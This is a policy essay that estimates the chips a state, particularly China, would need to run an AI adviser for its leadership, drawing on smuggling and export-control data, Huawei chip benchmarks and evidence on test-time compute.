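But hardly anyone in a government needs such speed. People read at about 5 or 6 tokens a second, and an agent that prepares tomorrow's briefing overnight can run slowly. The exception is a crisis in which a minister has to wait for a long chain of reasoning to finish before acting. A state could reserve fast servers for this. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, a program that gives a whole eight-chip B200 server to one request, and got 340 tokens a second with GLM-5, a smaller open-weight model. Ten ministers with a server each would use 80 chips.

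How the chips are connected also affects how many tokens they can process. At roughly 100 tokens a second per user, a GB300 chip in a linked rack handled about three times as many tokens as a B300 in an ordinary server, although the two have nearly the same processor. A state with a thousand chips in separate servers can therefore process fewer tokens at that speed than one with a thousand in linked racks, but the eight-chip minimum stays the same.

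### What would raise the count

The adviser has to keep working when a chip fails, so even the smallest system needs a spare server. It may also need a second site, in case of an attack or a power cut. If secret and top-secret work have to run on separate networks, as they do at the Pentagon, each network needs its own chips and its own copy of the weights.

For a small leadership, these requirements multiply. Running two networks at each of two sites, with a working server and a spare for each network at each site, takes eight servers and 64 chips to serve the same 50 people. For a large leadership, separate networks matter less because they divide the work and each still has enough requests to fill its batches. A backup site that can carry the full load still doubles the total, for example from 1,000 chips to 2,000.

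Older chips raise the count much more. Nvidia's H200, from the generation before the B200, handled only 70 tokens a second per chip with K3, counting input and output, against 11,814 for the GB300 in the comparison above. The test had about one session running on the H200s at a time and dozens on the GB300s, so some of the gap reflects batching rather than the chips. But SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* concludes that this generation struggles to serve K3 at all. A state that has only such chips would probably do better with a smaller model, though its adviser would be weaker. K2.6 needs about 500 gigabytes for its weights, so it fits on a single server with eight H200s and leaves half the memory free.

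A stolen closed model is the hardest to estimate, because the leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their models. Epoch AI guesses from prices that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is considerably larger than K2.6. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for it, and even if half of that price is profit, serving it would cost nearly four times as much.

Suppose the stolen model had 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as K3. With 4-bit weights, it would take up 5 terabytes and need about 20 B300s, which in practice means three servers. If the thieves got it in 16-bit form and didn't want to risk compressing it, it would take up 20 terabytes and need about 80 chips, slightly more than a full rack. The minimum would still be in the tens of chips, but the number needed for a heavy workload would grow with the active parameters. A model with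 three times as many active parameters as K3 could need 2,700 chips in the large case, up from 900.

Thieves would also have to write or steal the software that runs the model. When LMSYS first got K3 working, its software ran a single request at 44 tokens a second, and fifteen rounds of optimisation raised that to 113 on the same kind of task. The engineers had help from both Moonshot and Nvidia. They also trained a draft model specially for K3, which gave a further speedup of about three times. A state with a stolen model would get no help from the model's developer, so in the first months it might need several times as many chips for the same work. Good engineers could close much of that gap, and it would hardly matter for a small office with an almost idle server.

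### Compared with training and serving the public

A training run of 10^26 operations is a common yardstick for frontier models. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, can carry out about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, it completes about 3 × 10^21 operations, so the run needs about 32,000 H100s to finish in that time.

Chips of the B200 and B300 generation each count as about 2.5 H100-equivalents by rated arithmetic speed. The smallest adviser runs on eight B300s, or 20 H100-equivalents, which is 1/1,600 of the hardware used for the training run. A thousand such chips equal 2,500 H100-equivalents, or about 8% of that hardware.

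A training run of 10^26 operations is a rough yardstick. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that. If a competitive model took only a third as many, the run would need about 11,000 H100s for the same 90 days, and the largest advisers, at a thousand chips, would be nearly a quarter of its size.

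Building a model takes more computing than the final training run alone. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent about 7 billion dollars on computing in 2024, with about 5 billion going to research and development and 2 billion to serving users. The final training runs of the models it released accounted for a minority of the research and development spending. Most of the rest went to experiments and to models that the company never released. A state that copies the finished weights avoids the computing costs of research and development.

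Serving the public requires processing far more tokens than advising a state's leaders. Google said that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, a figure that Epoch AI thinks very likely includes input. With input counted at 25 tokens for each output token, the middle case averages about 300,000 tokens a second over the day, or 1/4,000 of Google's traffic. The large case averages 1/400 of it.

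Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that these provide roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. A thousand chips would be 0.03% of the number sold. Most states could also afford to rent the chips. SemiAnalysis gives a retail rental price of 3 dollars per hour for each B300. At that price, eight chips cost about 210,000 dollars a year and a thousand cost about 26 million.

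## Counting the chips a rival can reach

China gets AI chips in four ways. Chinese companies make some, smugglers bring in others, the US government licenses the sale of a few types, and Chinese firms rent many more in data centres abroad. Analysts usually count all of them in H100-equivalents (H100e), which compare chips by their rated arithmetic speed. An AI adviser needs between 20 H100e (one server of eight B300s) and about 2,500 H100e (a thousand B300s).

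### Chips made in China

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, totaling 880,000 H100e of computing power. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips, totaling 23 million H100e. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's range.

The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI therefore built its estimate by asking how many chips each source of memory could support:

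| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The split is uncertain, though the total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's plans. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the last of that stockpile to go into chips this year. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese memory makers and smugglers. With Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

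That severely limits a country that wants to train many frontier models, but hardly limits one that wants an AI adviser. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are each equivalent to about half an H100, so together they provide about 120,000 H100e, nearly 50 times what a thousand-chip adviser needs.

### Smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI based this figure on two estimates of the trade, one from where chips leave legal supply chains and one from where dealers sell them in China.

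For the first estimate, Epoch AI added up cases from indictments and press investigations, which total about 157,000 chips, or nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases account for most of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company. In the other, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. Epoch AI then scaled the total down for allegations that may be false or overstated, and up for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment affects the estimate far more. Its median assumption is that a quarter of diverted computing power becomes known, but the range runs from 10% to 80%.

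The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100e over the two years, compared with 530,000 from the case list. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulations, giving more weight to the case list, but the result is still nearer the higher figure because both distributions have long upper tails. The agreement between the two estimates is mildly reassuring, though both rely partly on the same press investigations.

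Trade data, which that estimate did not use, are consistent with it. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per chip in the Supermicro case, the gap of about $3 billion would buy around 100,000 chips. Adding these to the total could double-count chips that appear in the indictments.

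For an adviser, the type of chip matters more than the total number. Kimi K3 runs well on Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300) and badly on the previous Hopper generation (the H100 and H200). Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about 280,000 chips in 2025, roughly half of them Blackwells. At 16 B200s for each copy of K3, those 140,000 Blackwells could run nearly 9,000 minimal advisers. If smugglers brought in only 110,000 chips, Epoch AI's low estimate, and half were Blackwells, they could run more than 3,000.

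The trade also handles orders large enough to supply an adviser. One dealer told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Those were older chips, but 200 or 300 B300s would be enough for the 90 chips in the middle case and a backup site.

### Licensed sales

Companies publish their sales, so legal purchases are the easiest to count. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts them at 460,000 H100e up to the end of 2025. By number, most of the chips are H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules of the time. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025.

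The H20s count for only 224,000 H100e because their rated arithmetic speed is low. But they have unusually fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference. Counting in H100e therefore undervalues a large stock of chips that would suit an adviser that runs on a model smaller than K3.

In December 2025 the United States also authorised sales of the more powerful H200. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "very few shipments", according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. Sales later grew, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold 2.4 billion dollars' worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 25. In November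 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had ended and gave no reason.

At 30,000 to 40,000 dollars a chip, 2.4 billion dollars buys 60,000 to 80,000 H200s. That fits a Reuters report, carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. But Reuters also reported there that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, which would have cost around 20 billion dollars. The two unnamed people who gave Reuters the 600,000 figure were probably wrong, unless Nvidia still owns most of those chips or buyers paid for them in another period.

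Whatever the size of the stockpile, the Chinese government is limiting it. It wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology and has approved imports only in limited quantities. Most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, has to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). But a government can exempt itself from its own import policy. If China's leaders wanted a few hundred of these chips for an adviser, the main obstacle would be the conditions on the American licences, which they might not respect.

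Chinese companies can also buy weaker chips. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over 35 billion dollars.

### Computing rented abroad

Renting is the largest channel in ChinaTalk's count and the least certain. The median estimate is about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk started from data centres that Chinese companies are known to use, mostly in Southeast Asia. The largest is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk then added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered arrangements. It also asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, but none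 disclosed it.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold between 2022 and 2025 are available to rent.

But rented chips are poorly suited to running a leadership adviser, because the supplier could spy on it or cut it off, just as a company could with its chatbot. Any stolen weights would also have to be stored in a foreign company's building. Rented chips help mainly by freeing chips at home, since a company that moves its customers' work to Malaysia has more to lend to the government.

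### China's total and the adviser's share

ChinaTalk adds up the four channels and gets 2.8 million H100e, about an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total at the time. The count runs to roughly the end of 2025.

| Channel | Median, H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
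| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Using Epoch AI's higher median for smuggling would raise the total to about 3 million. Without the rented chips, which an adviser can't safely use, ChinaTalk's figure falls to 1.8 million.

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* starts from demand and also arrives at 2.8 million H100e. Its author, who hadn't seen the first estimate, estimated that China's chatbots, business software, surveillance and other services keep 237,000 H100e busy at any moment. If chips assigned to inference are busy 55% of the time, China needs 431,000 for inference, plus 128,000 for training, or roughly 558,000 in all. The author assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given time, with the rest in transit, in reserve or waiting for the next training run.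 Dividing by 20% gives 2.8 million, but using 10% would give 5.6 million and using 30% would give 1.9 million. Since the 20% is largely a judgement based on conversations, the match between the two totals is weak evidence for either.

A reader's comment on the first article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop (10^15 operations a second), so this would be 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million inside China. But the comment doesn't give the number format behind the official figure, and a different format could easily change the H100e count by a factor of two.

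These totals go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Huawei's expected 2026 output alone would bring the stock inside China to about 2.7 million H100e.

Even against the older, lower totals, an adviser takes a tiny share:

| Adviser | B300s | H100e | Share of 2.8 million | Share of the 1.8 million inside China |
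|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | 20 | 0.0007% | 0.001% |
| Small case with spares, two networks and two sites | 64 | 160 | 0.006% | 0.009% |
| Middle case, 25,000-token inputs | 90 | 225 | 0.008% | 0.01% |
| Large case, 25,000-token inputs | 900 | 2,250 | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| A thousand chips and a full backup site | 2,000 | 5,000 | 0.2% | 0.3% |

No single user could draw on the whole national stock that these percentages are based on. Private companies own most of the chips and have customers waiting for them. Some of the chips are A100s from 2020, some have burnt out, and some are still in crates. A fairer comparison is with the 237,000 H100e that ChinaTalk estimates are running inference at any moment. A thousand-chip adviser would take about 1% of that. Another is with a single company's holdings. An internet company with 10,000 H200s would notice if the government took the equivalent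 of 2,500 of them, but it might not notice the loss of 20.

This mistake matters least for China's top leaders, because they can claim chips ahead of everyone else. It matters much more for an ordinary ministry or for any project that needs hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Running the model on Huawei's chips

A chip's rated arithmetic speed is also a poor guide to how fast it generates text. By rated speed, a GB300 equals only about 2.5 H200s, but the gap between them in the K3 tests was far larger. Rated speeds may mislead in the same way for Huawei's chips, because their software is newer than Nvidia's.

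A model's weights don't depend on the chip, but the program that multiplies them does. Nvidia's CUDA software has a fast routine for nearly every operation a model performs, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, covers fewer. Engineers who move a model to Ascend chips therefore have to write or adapt the missing routines, convert the weights to a number format the chip handles well, and divide the model among the chips. They also have to compare its outputs with those of a trusted copy, since a faulty routine can produce fluent nonsense. A model with an unusual design, such as K3 with its two kinds of attention, takes more work to move than a conventional one.

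Others have already done much of the work of getting the leading Chinese open-weight models to run on Chinese chips. By July 2026, Huawei's version of vLLM included code for DeepSeek V4, and vLLM's instructions for K3 link to a version for Huawei's Ascend chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese-made chips have started to power inference for popular models.

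Huawei's best published results date from 2025. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, tested the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 on a machine that links 384 Ascend 910 chips. They limited how long each user could wait for a token and measured how many tokens each chip wrote in total:

| Longest wait per token | Minimum speed for each user, tokens per second | Output tokens per second per chip |
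|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 20 | 1,943 |
| 30 ms | 33 | 974 |
| 15 ms | 67 | 538 |

The figure of 1,943 is usually the one to compare with Nvidia's chips, and it lies within the range of 1,850 to 2,325 that the paper gives for H800s and H100s. But it corresponds to 20 tokens a second, which is slower than the 35 or so that users find acceptable, so 974 is the better figure for an adviser.

We can roughly estimate the chips needed for the middle case, which writes 46,000 tokens a second in its busiest hour. At 974 tokens a second per chip, writing takes 47 chips. With 25 input tokens for each output token, the system also has to read 1.15 million tokens a second. Zuo and colleagues measured a reading speed of 5,655 tokens a second per chip, so reading takes about 200 more chips, for a total of about 250 for R1. K3 has 2.8 times as many active parameters (104 billion against 37 billion), so it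 needs about 700 chips, or nearly two of Huawei's 384-chip machines. The true number could be higher, because the tests used inputs of only about 4,000 tokens.

The same work takes 90 B300s. Based on rated arithmetic alone, it should take about 290 Ascend 910Cs, since each counts as roughly three quarters of an H100. Most of the difference probably comes from number formats. Blackwell chips calculate much faster with 4-bit numbers, and a rating based on 8-bit arithmetic doesn't reflect that speed.

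Seven hundred chips is still less than 0.2% of the 910Cs that Huawei will probably make this year. The large case would need ten times as many, or under 2%.

The number of chips a small office needs again depends on memory. Sixteen of the newer Ascend 950PRs have 2 terabytes between them, enough for the 1.56 terabytes K3 needs. Epoch AI puts each chip's memory speed at 1.6 terabytes a second, a fifth of a B300's. However, K3 uses only about 52 gigabytes of weights for each token, which sixteen chips could fetch in 2 milliseconds at their rated speed. With Epoch AI's corrections for real systems, a single user would get about 85 tokens a second. The same method gives 130 for eight GB300s, for which vLLM measured 111. If Huawei's software made the system run a third as fast, the user would still get 28 tokens a second, around five times reading speed.

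Running K3 on the older 910C would take more chips. Zuo and colleagues ran R1 with 8-bit weights, and at that precision K3 would take up about 3 terabytes, which in practice means 32 chips.

Everyone who wrote the paper worked for Huawei or for SiliconFlow, a company that offers its models on Huawei's machines. They also assumed, rather than measured, that the large model would accept 70% of the draft tokens in speculative decoding. ChinaTalk considers the quality of Huawei's chips and software an open question until outsiders test them as they test Nvidia's. Epoch AI points out that Huawei also hasn't published the network measurements needed to judge its next machine, which is supposed to link 8,192 chips.

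Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, gives a much less flattering account from outside the company. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a single machine with 16 Ascend 910 devices. One graded other models' answers and the other interpreted images. Yu had to make twelve changes to the code of Huawei's vLLM plug-in to get them to work. Faults inside the chips repeatedly crashed the program, so Yu set up a monitor that checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it when it failed. Yu also had to leave several features that speed up inference turned off because they crashed or gave wrong results.

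The grading model worked best with about four streams of requests. With six, the queue filled up and each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed. In Huawei's own test, each chip had handled 96 requests.

If every 16-device machine could serve only four agents, the middle case's 1,300 simultaneous agents would need 5,200 devices. That estimate is surely too high. Yu tested one machine with one version of the software, describes the measurements as coarse, and expects later releases to fix several of the defects. Still, a state that plans with Huawei's published speeds could end up needing several times as many chips as it has. China could make up the difference, since 5,200 devices is well under 1% of Huawei's yearly output. A small office's five simultaneous requests would take two of these machines instead of one. Each machine has only 1 terabyte of memory, which is too little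 for K3, so the office would have to run a smaller model such as K2.6.

Yu found that an error in how the software passed data between groups of chips corrupted the image model's output without any crash or warning, a defect that would worry a government more than slow answers. Yu also found that a system could start up normally and go wrong only when real requests arrived. Comparing results with those from a trusted copy of the model catches such errors, which is one reason for a state to keep a few Nvidia chips even if it runs the adviser on Ascend. Yu eventually got both models to run correctly, and concluded that the engineering costs more than the hardware.

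### A smaller or sanctioned state

A state with no chip industry has to buy or borrow its adviser's hardware, but for a private office it needs only one or two servers. Dealers' prices in mainland China give some idea of the cost. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October 2026 they were asking more than 6 million yuan (about 900,000 dollars) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price of a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan (about 3 million dollars) for one with Blackwell chips. The H200 server could run K2.6, but K3 would need B300s, or two servers of B200s. The full arrangement of 64 Blackwell chips, with spares, two networks and two sites, would cost about 25 million dollars. That is a lot for a poor country's cabinet office, but a sanctioned state that already pays for missiles or a large security service could afford it.

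Stopping such a purchase means intercepting one or two crates. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes orders of 6 and 60 chips as well as huge ones, and in 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors selling restricted chips online. Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale, so a foreign buyer's agent could look for a server in China, but would then have to get it home. Epoch AI assumes that a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but that quarter includes cases investigators discover long afterwards, when the server is already running.

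Keeping the server running may be harder than buying it. Nvidia won't service smuggled machines, so the state needs spare parts and repair technicians, as well as engineers who can run the model. If the country is under sanctions, many of those people may have emigrated.

Most small states have simpler options. If they aren't under sanctions, they can rent eight B300s for about 210,000 dollars a year and accept the risk to their secrets. They could also buy 32 Ascend 950DTs from Huawei, enough to hold K3, for about 640,000 dollars, based on Epoch AI's assumed price of around 20,000 dollars each. But Huawei can't make enough chips for its customers at home, and a small foreign buyer would probably get them only if the Chinese government wanted it to have them.

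## Adding long reasoning, many agents and simulation

The chip counts so far assume that each person uses a fixed number of tokens a day. Leaders could instead use far more tokens on each important question, by letting the model reason for hours or by running thousands of copies on the same problem. If this extra computation, known as test-time compute, greatly improves advice, a rival with a few servers would get much worse advice than a state with a hundred thousand chips. Export controls could then limit the quality of the rival's advice, even though they couldn't keep it from having an AI adviser.

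### Ways to spend more on a question

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and often checks them or changes its approach. At 100 tokens a second, a user waits about 17 minutes if the model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 10 seconds for 1,000 tokens.

The model can also make many separate attempts at a question. A program that tests the answers, another copy of the model, or a person then picks the best one. The attempts can run at the same time, so the user waits little longer than for a single attempt.

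A team of agents divides up the work. Each agent takes a series of steps, such as reading a document or running a program, and calls the model at each one. In a simulation, copies of the model play the governments in a crisis or the parties to a negotiation, and staff run the same scenario many times to compare opening moves.

The number of output tokens is always roughly attempts × steps × tokens per step. The table gives the formula for each method, with an invented example.

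| Method | Formula for output tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | tokens in one attempt | 100,000 |
| Many attempts with a selector | attempts × (tokens per attempt + tokens the selector writes) | 1,000 × (20,000 + 1,000) = 21 million |
| Team of agents | agents × steps × tokens per step | 100 × 200 × 1,000 = 20 million |
| Repeated simulation | options × runs × actors × turns × tokens per turn | 20 × 1,000 × 6 × 20 × 2,000 = 4.8 billion |

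The 90 chips in the middle case can generate 46,000 tokens a second, so they would finish either the thousand attempts or the team's work in under eight minutes. The simulation would take them 29 hours if nobody else were using them, and a thousand chips would take less than three hours.

The formulas leave out input tokens. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens at each of 200 steps, and rereads all its earlier work each time, reads about 20 million tokens to write 200,000, though caching avoids most of that processing.

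### What extra inference has bought

OpenAI drew attention to test-time compute in September 2024 when it announced o1. The announcement included a chart showing that the model's accuracy on a hard mathematics test rose as it used more computing per question. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) tested another model on real software repairs, with up to 250 attempts at each. A single attempt fixed 15.9% of the problems, while 250 attempts included a working fix for 56%. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell et al., 2024) found that a small model with extra computing could beat one 14 times larger, though only on problems the small model already solved some of the time.

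In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord cites estimates that ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training, the main stage of training. The gains often level off once inference has grown by a few factors of ten, but the ceiling has been rising. An earlier version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), reproduces a chart of results on visual puzzles in which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computing as the small model o1-mini. The weakest system on the chart scored about 8% and o3 scored up to 88%. But o3 was also a better model, so inference doesn't explain the whole difference.

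Since then, developers have used far more computing power on single problems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, or method for proving who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. One researcher, not a specialist in the relevant mathematics, used a team of agents running Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses. The agents read the literature and ran experiments. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, a second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

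Finding, developing and verifying the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended. Some of those designers work at Leiden University, which accepts that the weakness is real in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

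The company spent about as much on a second target, a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher that has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Claude made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster, though the attack is still far too slow to use. Claude generated a billion output tokens doing this, as many as the 200 people in the middle case use in a day.

These figures give a rough estimate of how many chips the work needed. The AES work cost about $100 per million output tokens. If the HAWK work cost the same per token, it also took about a billion tokens. Over 60 hours, that is 4,600 tokens a second, a tenth of the rate in the middle case's busiest hour. A model the size of Kimi K3 would need about 9 chips to do this with 25,000-token inputs, and 40 to 110 with 128,000-token inputs. Mythos Preview may have several times as many active parameters as K3, but even then the work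 would need no more than a few hundred chips.

Anthropic's search of a DNA database used more agents but fewer tokens. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had copies of Claude search 1.9 billion clusters of proteins for unusual members of a family of enzymes. One agent carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens (Constantin 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes and filed 19 reports for people to read. One report described an enzyme whose gene lies beside a long run of repeated DNA, a layout that resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system.

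That is about 2,800 tokens a second for the whole search, or three a second per session. An agent writing at 100 tokens a second would finish its share in 38 minutes, so either few of the sessions ran at once or the agents spent most of their time waiting for programs to finish. On average, the search produced as much as 28 agents writing nonstop, or less if the token count includes input. A model the size of Kimi K2.6 could have kept up this rate on about 20 chips, even with long inputs.

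The discovery's value is less clear, partly because nobody yet knows what the enzyme does. Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists had given only high-level direction. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a biologist in Copenhagen says that he and his colleagues had already spent four years working on these enzymes. The dispute doesn't change how much computing the discovery took.

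The programs that agents run can need more chips than the agents do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude had up to 12,500 H100-hours over a 48-hour session to run specialised models that design proteins and predict how they fold. Using all of those hours would take about 260 H100s running continuously, compared with the 225 H100-equivalents that the adviser needs in the middle case. A leadership that wanted its agents to run detailed physical simulations, of a missile defence for example, might need about as many chips for them.

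These cases show what a successful search cost at one budget. They don't show whether ten times as much inference would have found ten times as much, or anything more. Anthropic is also most likely to write up its best results. Its searches for attacks on several other well-known ciphers and hash functions produced improvements of less than tenfold, which it called fairly limited.

### Why the gains depend on a checker

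Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of being right. The chance that k attempts include at least one right answer is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 63% for a hundred attempts and over 99% for five hundred. If a program can recognise the right answer, the user gets nearly all of that gain.

Suppose the program also accepts 5% of the wrong answers. Of five hundred attempts, about 5 right answers and 25 wrong ones pass, so an accepted answer has about a one in six chance of being right. With five thousand attempts, about 50 right answers and 250 wrong ones pass, and the chance is still one in six. Extra attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but making accepted answers more reliable requires a better checker. In practice, Brown and colleagues found that the gains stalled after a few hundred attempts when they had no automatic test and chose answers by majority vote or with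 a model trained to score them.

Attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme, were very easy to check because an attack either recovers the key or fails. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, reports that the attack code ran in a few hours against a weakened "challenge instance" provided by HAWK's designers. According to the post, the problem was especially suitable for AI because the attack extended well-known tools and used no fundamentally new mathematics.

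The AES attack was much harder to check because it requires an impossibly large number of encrypted messages, so nobody can run it. Claude found it in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. They were not cryptographers and had to learn the field first. In protein design, a laboratory has to test whether the proteins work. For *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic also picked mostly well-studied targets so that it could compare its success rate with published ones.

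Most strategic advice has no such test. A government can't try a negotiating plan on the other side, see it fail, and start again with another. It has to choose among plans by judgement, and the quality of that judgement limits how much it gains from generating more plans.

A simple model shows how severe the limit is. Suppose plan quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the selector scores each plan with a random error whose standard deviation is 3. The top-scoring plan out of 10,000 will on average be 1.2 standard deviations better than a typical plan. A perfect selector would do about as well with five or six plans. Real errors may be worse than random ones. If the selector favours plans that are well written or that flatter the leader, generating more plans mostly produces better writing and more flattery.

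The time people have to read plans is another limit. One person would need 50 working days to read a thousand plans of 5,000 tokens each. In practice, another copy of the model has to do most of the selecting, and it may overlook the same things as the copies that wrote the plans.

### Forecasts, plans and simulated crises

Ord expects extra inference to help most with tasks that have objectively verifiable answers, such as mathematics and programming. But he also expects it to help with methodical reasoning and with work that takes people a long time, and planning a negotiation involves both. He suggests that a model could write many essays, edit them repeatedly and keep the most original and accurate, so selecting among outputs may be useful even where there is no right answer.

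Parts of a strategy can also have right answers. Agents can check whether a draft treaty contradicts an earlier one or whether a port can unload ships as fast as a plan requires, and they can work out what a tariff would cost. A minister can recognise a good option that nobody had thought of, much as a cryptographer can recognise a clever idea. A few hundred attempts to find such an option might well be worthwhile, and a server running a small adviser could make them in hours rather than months.

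Forecasting is a harder case, because averaging many estimates removes random scatter but leaves any error that the estimates share. Suppose a model's estimates of the chance of a coup are on average 8 percentage points too high, and separate attempts scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single estimate then typically misses by about 13 points. Averaging a hundred estimates reduces the miss to just over 8 points, and averaging ten thousand leaves it at 8. Running more copies of the same reasoning won't correct the shared error, though longer reasoning or better research might.

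A government could at least measure whether longer reasoning improves its forecasts once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If longer reasoning improved the average score by 0.01, and the improvement had a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, a test would need about 800 settled questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A government can collect that many questions about next month's exchange rates and votes in parliament, but not about wars between nuclear powers. None of Anthropic's 2026 cases tested strategic advice, so they are weak evidence that using a billion tokens on a foreign-policy question would improve the answer.

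Repeated simulation has worked very well in games. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. When its neural network chose moves without searching ahead, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a professional. When the network guided a search through possible moves and replies, the rating was 5,185. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s.

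Go has fixed rules, a limited set of moves and an undisputed winner, so a program can learn something true about Go from every simulated game. A simulated crisis shows only how a language model behaves when it plays a foreign leader. If the model wrongly predicts that this leader would back down, a thousand runs will repeat the error, and their agreement will make the prediction look more reliable than it is. Good intelligence about the real leader would probably improve such a simulation more than extra chips would.

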